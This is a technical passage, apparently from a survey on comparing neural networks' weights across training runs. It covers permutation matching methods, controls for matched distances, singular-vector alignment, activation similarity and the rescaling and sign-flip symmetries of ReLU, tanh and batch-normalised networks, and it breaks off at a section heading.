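The outgoing weights matter because neurons with almost the same incoming weights can play different roles. Ainsworth and colleagues give an example with two networks that have no activation functions, each with one input x and two hidden layers of two neurons. In both networks, the first hidden layer has weights 1 and 1.01. One network's output depends only on the neuron with weight 1, so it is x, and the other's depends only on the neuron with weight 1.01, so it is 1.01x. An algorithm that uses only incoming weights pairs the neurons with equal weights, and averaging the two networks' weights then gives an output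 of about 0.5x. Weight matching instead pairs the two neurons that determine the outputs, and averaging gives 1.005x.

Weight matching's repeated passes also matter. For two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, the averaged network had 51.01% accuracy after weight matching, but only about 7% when Ainsworth and colleagues limited the method to one pass. With OT-Fusion, an earlier single-pass method by Singh and Jaggi, the averaged network had 1.38% accuracy.

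The algorithm can still stop at a pairing that could be improved only by changing several layers at once. Crisostomi found that the accuracy of the averaged network varied by up to 10% with the random order in which the algorithm visited the layers. He also points out that matching network A to network B may not give the reverse of matching B to A. Weight distance is the same in both directions, so if there is a unique best pairing and the two results disagree, at least one search missed it. Running the search in both directions, with several random orders, is therefore a useful check that takes little compute.

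Errors also accumulate over longer chains of matchings. Crisostomi matched three networks in a cycle and applied the three reorderings in turn to the first network. Its weights ended up at a distance of about 41 from the originals instead of 0. Even perfect pairwise matchings need not return a network to its original order, so his own method matches every network to one shared reference order, which guarantees that they do. It also updates all the layers together, and its results did not vary with the seed.

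### Soft pairings with the Sinkhorn method

Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, also update all layers at once. They replace each permutation matrix with a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and column adds up to 1, so a neuron can be partly paired with several neurons in the other network. The Sinkhorn method produces such a table from any table of scores. It replaces each score s with exp(s/τ), then alternately divides each row by its sum and each column by its sum until every row and column adds up to 1. The smaller τ is, the closer the result is to an all-or-nothing pairing.

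For network A and its twin, the dot products of the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights are 10 and 5 for the two correct pairs and 2 for each of the two wrong ones. The Sinkhorn method gives each correct pair a share of 0.996 with τ = 1, but only 0.63 with τ = 10.

A small change in the scores changes a soft pairing only slightly, so gradient descent can improve the scores for every layer. The final pairing must still be a true permutation, because a soft pairing blends neurons and generally changes the network's function.

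To test the method, Guerrero Peña and colleagues tried to match networks with randomly reordered copies of themselves, so a pairing with distance zero exists. They used 50 networks in each of nine settings, with two, four or eight hidden layers and either random or trained weights. The Sinkhorn method always found the correct pairing. Weight matching sometimes left a few neurons in the wrong place, most often in networks with random weights and two hidden layers. Reordered copies are an easier test than independently trained networks, for which nobody knows the best pairing.

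Gradient descent can also minimise the loss halfway between the two networks instead of their weight distance. For networks with two hidden layers trained independently on CIFAR-10, the average loss barrier was 1.23 before matching, 0.27 after weight matching and 0.19 after Sinkhorn matching on distance. Minimising the midpoint loss reduced the barrier to 0.05. The pairing with the lowest barrier is not necessarily the one with the smallest distance, so a matched distance means little unless the report states what the matching minimised.

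The Sinkhorn method generally needs more memory than methods based on the assignment problem. Guerrero Peña and colleagues' implementation also did not support residual connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output in networks such as ResNets.

### Matching on activations

Another approach, activation matching, pairs neurons by their outputs. It runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the neurons in each hidden layer so that the total squared difference between their outputs is as small as possible. Since a neuron's output does not depend on its position or on how its inputs are ordered, each layer is a separate assignment problem that can be solved exactly. Ainsworth and colleagues found that pairing by correlation worked equally well.

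On the four inputs used earlier, network A's x1 neuron outputs 3, 3, 0 and 0, and its x2 neuron outputs 1, 0, 1 and 0. The twin produces the same two lists with the neurons swapped, so the squared differences between paired neurons' outputs add up to 0 for the correct pairing and 14 + 14 = 28 for the wrong one.

Activation matching requires suitable data. If two neurons in a layer output zero on every test example, their activations don't determine which pairing is better. Neurons can also have the same activations on the data but different weights. If a layer's two inputs are always equal, a neuron with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) have identical outputs, although their squared weight distance is 2. Activation matching may therefore pair neurons that have the same outputs without minimizing the weight distance.

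Sharma and colleagues compared the two approaches, mostly on VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Weight matching worked as well as activation matching for wide, fully trained networks, but it failed on networks trained for fewer than about 80 passes through the data and on pruned networks (those with many weights removed). Good pairings existed in both cases. The pairing found at the end of training reduced the error barrier from around 70% to between 3% and 8% at every stage. A pairing computed from the full networks also worked better on the pruned networks than one computed from the pruned networks themselves.

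This is likely because weight matching depends on large weights, which appear later in training. Removing the smallest weights did not affect the matching, but removing weights at random did. Sharma and colleagues concluded that activation matching is generally more robust, though not better in every case. Like Ainsworth and colleagues, they stress that failing to find a good pairing does not show that none exists.

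In very small networks, one can try every pairing. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks, each with two hidden layers of two neurons. Both perfectly classify points by whether x1 is negative and x2 is positive, but one tests x2 in its first hidden layer and x1 in its second, while the other does the reverse. None of the four possible reorderings removes the barrier between them, because a permutation can move a neuron within its layer but not to another layer. This hand-built example does not show that ordinary training produces such pairs.

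### Matched distances between unrelated networks

A matching algorithm produces a pairing for any two networks, even if their neurons have nothing in common. Zhu and colleagues prove that for independently initialised networks, under their assumptions about training, this pairing behaves like a random permutation of the neurons' positions. Selecting the best pairs still shortens the weight distance, just as it raises the average correlation between unrelated kernels.

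We can estimate the size of this effect for the two random 512-by-512 layers from the previous section, which were 45.3 apart. The cosine between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other typically differs from zero by 0.04. With 512 candidates, matching can find most neurons a partner with a cosine about three times that large and positive, for an average of roughly 0.13. This shortens the distance by 7%, to about 42, although neither layer has been trained. For 64 random filters with 27 weights each, the same reasoning gives an average cosine of about 0.4 and shortens the distance by roughly a fifth.

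Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, found that matching shortened the distance between trained networks by at most about 20%, so the part of that reduction due to chance is not negligible. A matched distance should therefore be compared with a control, the distance that the same algorithm gives for unrelated random networks with the same layer sizes and norms. The artificial copies that Zhu and colleagues use for their p-values cannot serve as this control because they are random reorderings of one of the networks. A perfect matching would undo the reordering and give the same distance for every copy.

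Loss barriers also need a control. Sharma and colleagues cite a proof by Entezari and colleagues that two random networks with one hidden layer, if wide enough, very probably have a reordering that removes the barrier between them. Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, proves a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As that layer becomes wider, some reordering brings the two networks' average gradients at initialisation arbitrarily close, relative to their size. Intuitively, if the number of inputs stays fixed, a very wide random layer contains a close partner for almost any neuron. Matched networks can therefore agree well before any training, so in wide networks good agreement alone is not evidence that the two learned the same features.

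### Counting the swaps

Matching also yields the permutation itself, which the matched distance leaves out. Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2024), in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, measure its size by the smallest number of pairwise swaps needed to produce it. Any permutation can be split into cycles, and a cycle of k neurons takes k − 1 swaps. For example, neuron 1 might move to position 4, neuron 4 to position 2 and neuron 2 to position 1, while neurons 3 and 5 trade places. The cycle of three takes two swaps and the cycle of two takes one, so the total is three.

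Xiao and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One network started from random weights. The others started from the same weights with the hidden neurons reordered by between 0 and 511 swaps, and saw the training examples in a different random order. After training, both the weight distance and the loss barrier between the first network and a reordered one increased strongly with the number of swaps. When they matched the neurons of the trained networks, they recovered almost exactly the original number of swaps.

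These networks are related because they all began as reordered copies of one set of weights. Part of the increase in distance existed before training, because reordering pairs each displaced neuron with an unrelated one. The more informative result is that training hardly disturbed the original order, so matching could still recover it afterwards. The experiment used a single small architecture, and deeper networks may behave differently.

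Xiao and colleagues propose reporting the squared matched distance together with the number of swaps. The number of swaps shows how far someone has shuffled the neurons of related networks since they shared an order, but it is not very informative for independent networks. A random permutation of 512 neurons has about seven cycles on average and therefore takes about 505 swaps, so nearly every independent pair would score close to the maximum of 511, however similar or different the two functions are. For network A and its twin, the distance is 0 and the number of swaps is 1, because a single swap makes the weights identical.

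## How far apart the layers remain after pairing

Even the best pairing that an algorithm finds usually leaves most of the weight distance in place. Ito and colleagues measured how much remains in their 2024 analysis of weight matching. They trained networks that differed only in their seeds, reordered the second network of each pair with the Sinkhorn method to minimise the weight distance, and then averaged the two sets of weights. The small networks had three hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons and learned to classify MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The larger ones were versions of VGG11 and ResNet20, 4 and 16 times wider than usual, trained on CIFAR-10. Each figure below is an average over five merges, with the loss barrier measured halfway between the two networks:

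| Network and data | Distance before matching | Distance after matching | Shortened by | Loss barrier | Barrier predicted from the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.035 | 2.96 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.167 | 7.52 |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.183 | 0.93 |
| Small network, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.033 | 0.04 |

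A negative barrier means the averaged network had a lower loss than the two originals. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so all four barriers are small. Averaging hurt accuracy more than loss. In another set of merges, the averaged VGG11 was about 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and the averaged ResNet20 was about 3 points less accurate.

The reductions in distance correspond to modest cosines. If two networks have equal norms and are orthogonal before matching, a 6.6% reduction means that the cosine rose from 0 to about 0.13, and a 20.3% reduction means that it rose to about 0.36. Part of the reduction is due to chance, since matching shortens the distance between unrelated 512-by-512 layers by about 7%, roughly a third of the reduction in the small networks. In the widened CIFAR-10 networks, the filters in the largest layers have thousands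 of weights, and the same reasoning gives a chance reduction of only 1% or 2%.

Ito and colleagues also tested whether the remaining distance was small enough to explain the low barriers. If two networks are close together, the shape of the loss near each of them predicts the loss in between. Leaving out a term for the slopes at the two ends, the prediction for the midpoint is

barrier ≈ d² × c / 8

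where d is the matched distance and c is the average curvature of the loss at the two endpoints, along the line between them. Except on MNIST, the predicted barriers were far too high, so the networks were too far apart for this approximation to hold. The formula also shows how little a shorter distance could have contributed. Shortening d by 7% lowers d² by only about 13%, which would leave most of a large barrier in place.

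### Why matching works without bringing the weights close

A weight matrix scales its input along a set of perpendicular directions (the right singular vectors), each by its own factor (the singular value), and maps the results onto another set of perpendicular directions (the left singular vectors). The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the singular values.

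Ito and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind with different seeds and found that corresponding hidden layers had almost the same singular values. In the output layer, the values differed between networks by roughly a constant factor, which does not change the class with the highest score. Most of the difference between the networks therefore lay in the directions of their singular vectors. Reordering neurons can change these directions but not the singular values.

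Let sᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ be the singular values, left singular vectors and right singular vectors of a layer in the first network, with a prime for the second network. Matching looks for the reorderings P (of the layer's own neurons) and Q (of the previous layer's neurons) that maximise the dot product between the two layers' weights, which equals

Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ s′ⱼ (uᵢ · Pu′ⱼ)(vᵢ · Qv′ⱼ)

Aligning a pair of directions that both have singular value 10 adds 100 to this sum, while aligning a pair that both have singular value 1 adds only 1. Matching therefore gives more weight to the directions that the layers stretch most.

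Ito and colleagues computed an overlap score for the singular vectors, which is 1 when all of them line up. Before matching, the score was almost zero. Matching raised the score more for directions with singular values at least 0.3 times the largest than for all directions together. But for VGG11 and ResNet20, the score reached only about 0.2.

This partial alignment was apparently enough because the inputs to a hidden layer mostly lie along the right singular vectors with large singular values. Ito and colleagues illustrate the effect with two 3-by-3 matrices that share only their leading singular vectors. Each matrix has a norm of about 1.65 and the two are 1.24 apart, but they give practically the same output for any input along the shared direction.

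Two layers can agree in the direction they amplify most and still be far apart. Suppose each layer has one singular value of 10 and 200 singular values of 1, so its squared norm is 100 + 200 = 300. If the layers are unrelated, the distance between them is typically √600, or about 24.5. If they agree in the leading direction and are unrelated in all the others, the squared distance is 2 × 200 = 400, so the distance is 20. That is only 18% shorter, even though the layers give the same output for any input along the leading direction.

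Widening a network strengthens this effect. Wider versions of VGG11 and ResNet20 had a smaller share of large singular values. After matching, their leading directions overlapped more than those of narrow versions, but the overlap across all directions was lower. Networks can therefore become easier to merge while a larger part of their weights remains unaligned.

### Low barriers at unchanged distances

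Ito and colleagues also found more direct evidence by searching for the pairing with the lowest loss at the midpoint, ignoring weight distance. For VGG11, this pairing gave a barrier of 0.06, but the distance stayed at about 800. For ResNet20, the barrier was 0.12 and the distance stayed at 711. The singular vectors were hardly aligned, so these merges must have worked for a different reason.

Pairings that minimise distance still have an advantage over pairings based on midpoint loss when there are more than two networks. Ito and colleagues reordered two networks to match a third, then merged those two without matching them directly. The barrier between them was 0.14 for VGG11 and 0.29 for ResNet20 with distance-based pairings, compared with 2.17 and 1.69 with pairings based on midpoint loss. The alignment of singular vectors carries over to further networks, whereas a low midpoint loss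 may apply to only one pair.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, matching shortened the distance by 27%, from 174.2 to 126.8, a larger reduction than in any of the smaller experiments. But the averaged network had only 40% accuracy, compared with about 76% for the originals, and its loss was 5.2 instead of 1.5. The singular values again agreed across seeds, and matching aligned the leading singular vectors fairly well, but the inputs to some layers did not lie mainly along those vectors. Ito and colleagues suggest that this is why the merge failed and that merging might work with a wider ResNet-50.

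These results count against using matched distance as a measure of functional difference. Reordering never changes what a network computes, so the two VGG11 networks differ in function by the same amount whether their weights are 746 or 800 apart. Most of the remaining distance can come from directions that the inputs hardly use. Across the five settings, the pair with the largest percentage reduction in distance was the only one that could not be merged. However, Ito and colleagues measured losses and accuracies rather than function distances, so their experiments do not rule out a weaker statistical link between matched distance and function.

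### Comparing activations layer by layer

Whole-network distances do not show which layers agree. Much of the research on this question compares neurons' activations, which can agree even where the weights differ.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a network similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. All four reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy. The researchers matched the units (neurons or convolutional filters) of two copies one to one by the correlation between their activations on the validation images. They also found each unit's best match when several units could share the same partner.

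Agreement was highest in the first convolutional layer and lowest in the fourth. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17%, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% in convolutional layers one to five. Even in the first layer, some filters had near-perfect counterparts, with correlations close to 1, but the worst-matched filters had correlations of only about 0.3.

A unit without a partner may still carry information that the other network has. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to represent faces where another uses five, so any one-to-one pairing would leave one filter over. When they predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, about five units were enough in the first layer and two or three in the second. In the later layers, the predictions were poor even without a limit on the number of units.

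Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) made the comparison of groups more rigorous in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They treat each neuron's activations on all the test inputs as a vector. Two groups of neurons match if every vector in each group is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors in the other. The similarity of two layers is the share of their neurons that belong to the largest such match.

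For most convolutional layers in VGG and ResNet networks, this similarity was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and the output, but even there Wang and colleagues found almost no matches between single neurons or small groups. They left open whether the networks learned different features or the test was unsuitable. The test is strict enough that a neuron Li and colleagues would count as having a good partner could fail it. If two neurons' activations have mean zero and a correlation of 0.9, each is still 44% of its own length away from the nearest multiple of the other.

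Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement near the output to the shared labels. Two accurate networks must give similar outputs, and since the last layer only computes weighted sums, the activations that enter it must contain similar information. This explanation fits the result for VGG16 on ImageNet, where the accuracy was lower and the agreement near the output disappeared. Near the input, both networks receive the same data, and a small filter can only respond to a few pixels, so the activations can differ less.

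Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared dozens of vision models using three methods of aligning their activations. Linear regression can transform one network's activations with any matrix to fit the other's, Procrustes alignment allows only rotations and reflections, and permutation matching only reorders the neurons. They scored each method by the correlation between the transformed activations and the other network's, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation. To save computation, they used only the value at the centre of each filter's output map, which may understate the agreement when features are slightly shifted.

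In the convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, all three scores declined with depth. Linear regression did only slightly better than Procrustes alignment, so most of the mismatch that a linear map could remove was a rotation or reflection. Permutation scores were lower, ranging from 0.20 to 0.72 across the layers of ResNet-18. The average Procrustes score for trained networks was about 2.5 times that for untrained networks in the first half of the network and almost 6 times in the second half.

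Kapoor and colleagues then tested whether the agreement extended to individual neurons. If two layers agree only up to a rotation, applying a random rotation to one of them should not affect how well permutation matching works. In the convolutional networks, the rotation nearly always made the matching worse. ResNet-18's scores were 10% to 202% higher with the original neurons than after rotation, depending on the layer. Individual neurons in these networks therefore correspond better than they would if the layers shared only their geometry.

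In vision transformers, by contrast, the rotation made no detectable difference. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result for nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each pair of copies, a 512-by-512 rotation aligned the activations that pass from layer to layer. These rotations were 32.0 away from the identity matrix and 29.6 away from the nearest permutation, which is about 7% closer. A random rotation shows exactly the same improvement, so reordering these activations achieves nothing beyond chance.

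Most of the alignment in Kapoor and colleagues' image networks appeared within the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. They conclude that the input data and the architecture contribute more to alignment than the final solution does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives more weight to the task, predicting that minimal solutions to hard tasks will be strongly aligned, and treats the above-chance permutation scores as support. The early timing counts against that explanation but does not refute it, because a single pass through ImageNet includes every labelled image, and a network may learn useful features before it reaches its best accuracy.

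On 17 sets of altered images, such as stylised ones, Kapoor and colleagues found that early layers remained about as similar as on ordinary photographs, while deeper layers diverged. The result of comparing activations therefore depends on the test images, as function distance does.

### First-layer weights

The first and last layers are also easier to compare by their weights, because inputs and outputs have the same order in every network. Only the rows of the first layer's matrix and the columns of the last layer's matrix need reordering.

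Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, show that trained first layers have more in common than the order of their inputs. They describe a set of K filters by its energy profile, which records how strongly the filters respond to different kinds of image pattern. First, they take all the small patches in the training images and compute their principal components, the perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on that best describe how patches vary. In photographs, these range from smooth patches to fine stripes. The profile's entry for direction uᵢ is then given by

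eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

where wₖ is the k-th filter.

Between VGG11 networks with different seeds, the correlation between energy profiles was 0.99 on CIFAR-10, 0.97 on CIFAR-100 and 0.99 on CelebA, a dataset of face images. Between VGG11 and ResNet-18, it was 0.80 to 0.92. The trained profiles had almost no positive correlation with those of the initial weights, so the agreement came from training.

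Two experiments suggest that these filters are not the best ones for recognising objects. When Chowers and Weiss replaced the correct labels with random ones, the resulting profiles had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the usual ones. When they left the first layer at its random initial weights and trained only the other layers, deep networks performed about as well as before.

Their explanation is that gradient descent responds to the statistics of the image patches. For a simplified network without activation functions, assuming that labels are uncorrelated with individual patch directions, they derive the profile after t training steps. Apart from a constant and a small remainder from the initial weights, it is

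eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the typical size of the patches' component along uᵢ. The labels do not appear in the formula. Early in training, eᵢ is roughly proportional to λᵢ, so a direction with twice the variation gets twice the energy. After very many steps it is proportional to 1/λᵢ, and the same direction gets half the energy. Real networks stop somewhere in between. The formula also fits the profiles of ordinary VGG and ResNet networks very well.

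Similar first layers are therefore weak evidence that two networks solve a task in the same way. The similarity may only reflect training on similar images for a similar number of steps.

Layers with similar energy profiles can also be far apart after pairing, because rotating the filters among themselves leaves the profile unchanged. Network A's hidden rows, (3, 0) and (0, 1), have squared energies of 4.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. The rows (2.12, 0.71) and (2.12, −0.71) have the same profile, but the best pairing leaves the two sets 2.42 apart, which is 77% of the norm of either set. Chowers and Weiss measured agreement between the filters as a group, whereas a short matched distance requires individual filters to agree.

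### Comparing deeper weights across seeds

Comparing deeper weights requires accounting for the different axes that the previous layer creates. For each layer, Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, find the rotation that best turns one network's input activations into the other's and apply it to the weights. They then compare the covariance matrices of the two layers' weights, which doesn't require pairing the neurons. A covariance matrix describes how the weights of a layer's neurons vary together, and its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which they vary most.

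For two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, the leading eigenvectors in the second layer corresponded after this rotation but not before it. Almost all of the networks' performance came from the directions in which Guth and Ménard could detect a correspondence. Their simplified networks used fixed spatial filters, so training only changed how each layer combined its channels. They had first found that the spatial filters of ordinary VGG networks vary along nearly the same few patterns in every layer after the first, even when the networks are trained on different datasets.

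Guth and Ménard describe a trained layer's covariance as the sum of a low-dimensional learned part and a random part that comes mostly from the initial weights. This would explain much of what Ito and colleagues found, although the two groups used different methods. Pairing can bring the learned parts closer, but each network keeps its own random part, which adds to the distance without much effect on the function. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) reports that, after alignment, the learned parts agree across ten networks trained from different initial weights. The estimated covariances also converge to a fixed limit as the networks become wider.

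Some parameters start with the same fixed values in every run. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* counts 98 such blocks of parameters among the 148 in Pythia-160M. If these blocks are still similar after training, it may only mean that they changed little, so a comparison across seeds should report them separately.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They grouped more than 1,200 models by architecture and looked for the directions that best describe how each layer's weights vary within a group. A few directions captured most of the variation, which they interpret as a sign that networks converge to a shared subspace regardless of their initial weights or task.

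Many of these models are not independent, though. The collection includes 500 LoRA adapters for the same language model, Mistral-7B, so their neurons have the same order from the start. Kaushik and colleagues' mathematical argument for applying results about functions to weights also assumes that all the models start from the same pretrained weights. They note that several of their collections do not meet this condition because they contain models trained from scratch, and they present the argument as motivation rather than proof.

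*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested whether small networks that learned modular arithmetic from different seeds shared a weight subspace. It compared the 60 leading weight directions of each network by their average cosine, which is 1 when two subspaces coincide. The average was 0.466 between seeds and 0.487 between random subspaces. By this measure, the networks had no more in common than chance, although rotating their internal representations showed that they had learned the same solution. Rotation did not produce a match for an untrained network or one trained on random labels, so it could not make just any two networks agree.

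## Rescaled neurons and normalisation layers

ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry as well as a permutation symmetry. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The weight distance between two networks therefore depends on the scale of every hidden neuron, even after the neurons are paired correctly.

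### Shifting weight between layers

For any positive number a, ReLU(at) = a ReLU(t). Take a hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v. Multiplying w and b by a and dividing v by a gives

(v/a) ReLU(aw · x + ab) = v ReLU(w · x + b)

so the next layer receives the same values as before. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, extend this to convolutional filters. There, a multiplies the whole filter and divides the weights with which the next layer reads that filter's output.

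Network A's x1 neuron has incoming weights (3, 0) and output weight 1. Rescaling it by 0.1 or by 10 gives two copies of network A with the same output for every input:

| Factor a | Incoming weights | Output weight | Hidden-layer distance from A | Output-layer distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.3, 0) | 10 | 2.7 | 9 |
| 10 | (30, 0) | 0.1 | 27 | 0.9 |

In general, the hidden-layer distance is 3|a − 1| and the output-layer distance is |a − 1|/a. The hidden-layer distance grows without limit as a increases, and the output-layer distance does so as a approaches zero. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, point out that rescaling can make the weight distance between ReLU networks in general arbitrarily large without changing the function they compute.

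The ratio of the two layer distances is 3a, which can be any positive number. A layer-by-layer profile can therefore show the larger distance in either layer, even though the function has not changed. In a deeper network, one could multiply the weights of layer 1 by 10, divide those of layer 5 by 10 and multiply the biases of layers 1 to 4 by 10. The profile would show large differences in layers 1 and 5, and none in the weights of layers 2 to 4.

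Dividing the distance by the layer's norm does not remove the effect of rescaling. The relative distances are 0.85 and 4.02 for a = 0.1, and 8.54 and 0.40 for a = 10. The cosine between the whole hidden layers also changes, falling to 0.58 for a = 0.1. Only the cosine between the incoming weights of individual neurons stays at 1.

### Sign flips in tanh networks

The tanh activation is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. It has no rescaling symmetry because it flattens out for large inputs. But tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists both sign flips and rescaling among the exact symmetries of networks with one hidden layer.

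If network A used tanh instead of ReLU, flipping the signs of both hidden neurons would change the hidden rows to (−3, 0) and (0, −1) and the output weights to (−1, −2). The distance from the original network would be 2√15, or about 7.75. This is twice the network's norm, the largest possible distance between two networks with that norm. Sign flips leave the norm unchanged, so they cannot produce a larger distance.

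A matching algorithm can handle sign flips directly because each neuron has only two options. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) do this for networks whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, which have the same symmetry. They pair neurons by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, then flip any neuron whose cosine similarity with its partner is negative.

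### Batch normalisation

Many image networks apply batch normalisation between a filter and its ReLU. This operation standardises the filter's weighted sums over a batch of examples. If z = w · x + b has mean m and standard deviation s over the batch, the output is

γ(z − m)/s + β

where γ and β are trained parameters. Multiplying w and b by a positive number a also multiplies z, m and s by a, so the output stays the same. The scale of the filter has no effect, and the next layer needs no adjustment. Adding a constant to the bias raises z and m equally, so the bias cancels too. (Software adds a tiny constant to s² to avoid dividing by zero, so the scale cancels only approximately for very small filters.)

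On the four inputs used earlier, a neuron with weights (3, 0) and no bias produces the sums 3, 3, −3 and −3. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 3, so the standardised values are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A neuron with weights (30, 0) and a bias of 7 produces the sums 37, 37, −23 and −23, which have mean 7 and standard deviation 30. Its standardised values are the same as the first neuron's, although the Euclidean distance between the two neurons, including the bias, is 27.9.

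Laurent and colleagues note that batch normalisation adds a second free scale to the existing one. One can still multiply γ and β by a positive number and divide the next layer's weights by it, so each filter has two free scales, plus a free bias if the network's designer kept one.

Folding the normalisation into the filter removes the extra freedom. After training, the network uses stored values of m and s, so a filter with weights γw/s and bias β + γ(b − m)/s computes the same output without a normalisation step. With γ = 1 and β = 0, both neurons in the example become (1, 0) with a bias of 0. The ordinary ReLU rescaling remains and needs one of the remedies below.

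### How far training and weight decay fix the scale

Ordinary training runs are unlikely to produce networks as extreme as the two rescaled copies of network A. Rescaling a neuron does not change the loss, so the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights are related. If the training steps are very small, |w|² + b² and |v|² change by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its initial value. For the x1 neuron, this difference is 8 in network A, about −100 in the copy with a = 0.1 and about 900 in the copy with a = 10. Real training steps are larger, so the rule is only approximate, but it is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that the variance of each layer's weights barely changed from seed to seed. Rescaling is a bigger concern when the training recipes differ, or when someone has deliberately rescaled a network to hide its origin.

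Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. It is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights, and this penalty does depend on scale. For a neuron without a bias, rescaling changes the neuron's share to a²|w|² + |v|²/a², which is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms. With small steps, the difference between the two squared norms shrinks by the factor

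exp(−2λT)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Weight decay would therefore fix the scale eventually, but training may end long before that.

Laurent and colleagues tested this on OptuNet, a 392-parameter network that classifies MNIST digits. For many trained copies, they compared the sum of squared weights with the smallest sum that rescaling could achieve. None of the copies reached the minimum. This is unsurprising, since the formula predicts that about 64% of the initial difference would remain under their training settings (λ = 0.0002 and T of about 1,100). Stronger weight decay or longer training would leave less, so this result does not show that scales stay equally unconstrained in larger networks.

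When a filter is followed by batch normalisation, its scale does not affect the loss. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the filter's weight vector w, so each gradient step makes the filter slightly longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. In long training with plain gradient descent, the two effects balance at a length proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Making the weight decay 16 times weaker would roughly double the filter's length. Two networks could therefore have quite different filter norms only because their training settings differed.

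### Unit-norm neurons

Pittorino and colleagues give every hidden neuron incoming weights of norm 1. Starting with the first hidden layer, they compute the norm of each neuron's incoming weights. They divide those weights and the bias by this norm and multiply the outgoing weights by it. Then they do the same in the second hidden layer, whose weights now include the factors from the first, and continue upward to the last hidden layer. For network A and its two rescaled copies, the result is:

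| Network | Hidden rows before | Output weights before | Hidden rows after | Output weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (3, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Copy with a = 0.1 | (0.3, 0), (0, 1) | (10, 2) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Copy with a = 10 | (30, 0), (0, 1) | (0.1, 2) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 2) |

All three networks now coincide, and every distance between them is 0.

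Pittorino and colleagues also rescale the output layer as a whole to a fixed norm. This preserves the predicted class but not the outputs, so it is not a symmetry as defined here. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, does not rescale the output layer, so the network's function stays exactly the same. Kutomanov also leaves neurons whose incoming weights are all zero unchanged, since no rescaling can give those weights norm 1.

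Once the incoming weights of every hidden neuron have norm 1, the distance between two neurons' incoming weights depends only on the angle between them. This distance ranges from 0 to 2 and is about √2 for unrelated neurons. Pittorino and colleagues then remove the permutation symmetry by matching neurons on the cosine similarity of their incoming weights, again from the first layer upward. The matching takes a single pass and ignores biases and outgoing weights, so it can miss a better pairing.

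They applied the method to fully connected networks, a small convolutional network and VGG16, each trained with three procedures that lead to solutions of different flatness. A solution is flat if small random changes to its weights hardly raise the training error. After normalisation and matching, flat solutions were consistently closer to each other than sharp ones. Matching was the main reason the barriers fell, while normalisation mainly affected the distances and the shape of the path. For VGG16, a barrier of about 20% training error remained even between flat solutions. They related distance to flatness and accuracy, but not to differences between the networks' outputs.

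Pittorino and colleagues acknowledge that other normalisations would also be reasonable. Theirs counts every neuron equally in the hidden-layer distance, including neurons with almost no effect on the output. One could equally give the outgoing weights norm 1 and move the scale into the incoming weights.

### The minimum-norm representative

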